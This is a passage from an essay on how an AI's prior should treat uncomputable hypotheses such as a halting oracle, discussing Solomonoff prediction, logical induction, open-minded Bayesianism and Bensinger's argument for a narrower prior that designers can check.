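An agent that gives positive probability to the claim that the box is an oracle still can't detect every wrong answer. Some programs run forever, but the axioms can't prove that they do. If the box wrongly answers "halts" for one of them, no proof from those axioms will contradict it, and the claim keeps a positive probability.

A computer can run the algorithm, but it is far too slow for practical use. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) raises the problem that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable hypothesis. The algorithm's final probabilities avoid this problem because they are only limit computable. Its daily estimates are computable, but they do not come from conditioning a single computable prior.

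In logical induction, new hypotheses come from a formal language that contains every claim expressible in its vocabulary. The agent does not need anyone to propose the oracle, but the designer has to choose the vocabulary and axioms in advance. Logical induction also does not specify actions, so to decide whether to buy the box, the agent would need another rule that turned its changing probabilities into choices.

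### Bensinger's case for a restricted prior

Bensinger has argued that an AI may need a narrower range of hypotheses than people have, because people find it much easier to use a self-correcting way of thinking than to design one. Designers have to understand a prior well enough to find its faults before they switch the AI on, and every kind of hypothesis they add makes this harder. He does not think designers should exclude strange ideas to protect the AI from them. If the AI gave such ideas reasonable priors, the evidence would soon count against the bad ones, and he regards uncomputable processes as more plausible than most strange ideas.

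Kolmogorov complexity is attractive because it gives one short rule for weighting all computable hypotheses, but it does not cover uncomputable ones. Bensinger therefore thinks designers need to know how likely an AI is to encounter an uncomputable process, how badly it would do without the right hypothesis, and whether there is a broader rule that people could still check. He expects designers to have time for only some extensions of the prior, and thinks they should choose those that would change the AI's decisions and that they cannot safely leave to the AI.

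The work on open-minded Bayesianism supports his point about difficulty. Wenmackers and Romeijn's rules look sensible, and they limit the prior available to new hypotheses. Five years later, Sterkenburg and de Heide published a proof that an agent following these rules could fail to learn a true hypothesis it had already formulated. An engineer who had built the rules into an AI might not have noticed the fault.

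But his argument is not a reason to prefer AIXI's prior to every wider one. A designer who moves one millionth of the prior to a halting oracle adds a single hypothesis, and the effects are easy to work out. An agent that can take in any hypothesis is much harder to check, because its behaviour depends on what people or other systems propose to it. Sterkenburg and de Heide's theorem shows that the agent's forecasts will eventually be right if somebody proposes the true hypothesis, but it does not show how the agent will act before then.

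Bensinger's condition about leaving extensions to the AI matters for uncomputable worlds because an AI that gives them zero probability would expect no benefit from extending its prior to include them. Its designers therefore could not count on it to do so later. One reader of Dai's list proposed studying how an AI might invent the concept of uncomputability, starting with how people came up with it, but none of these designs includes an account of that step.
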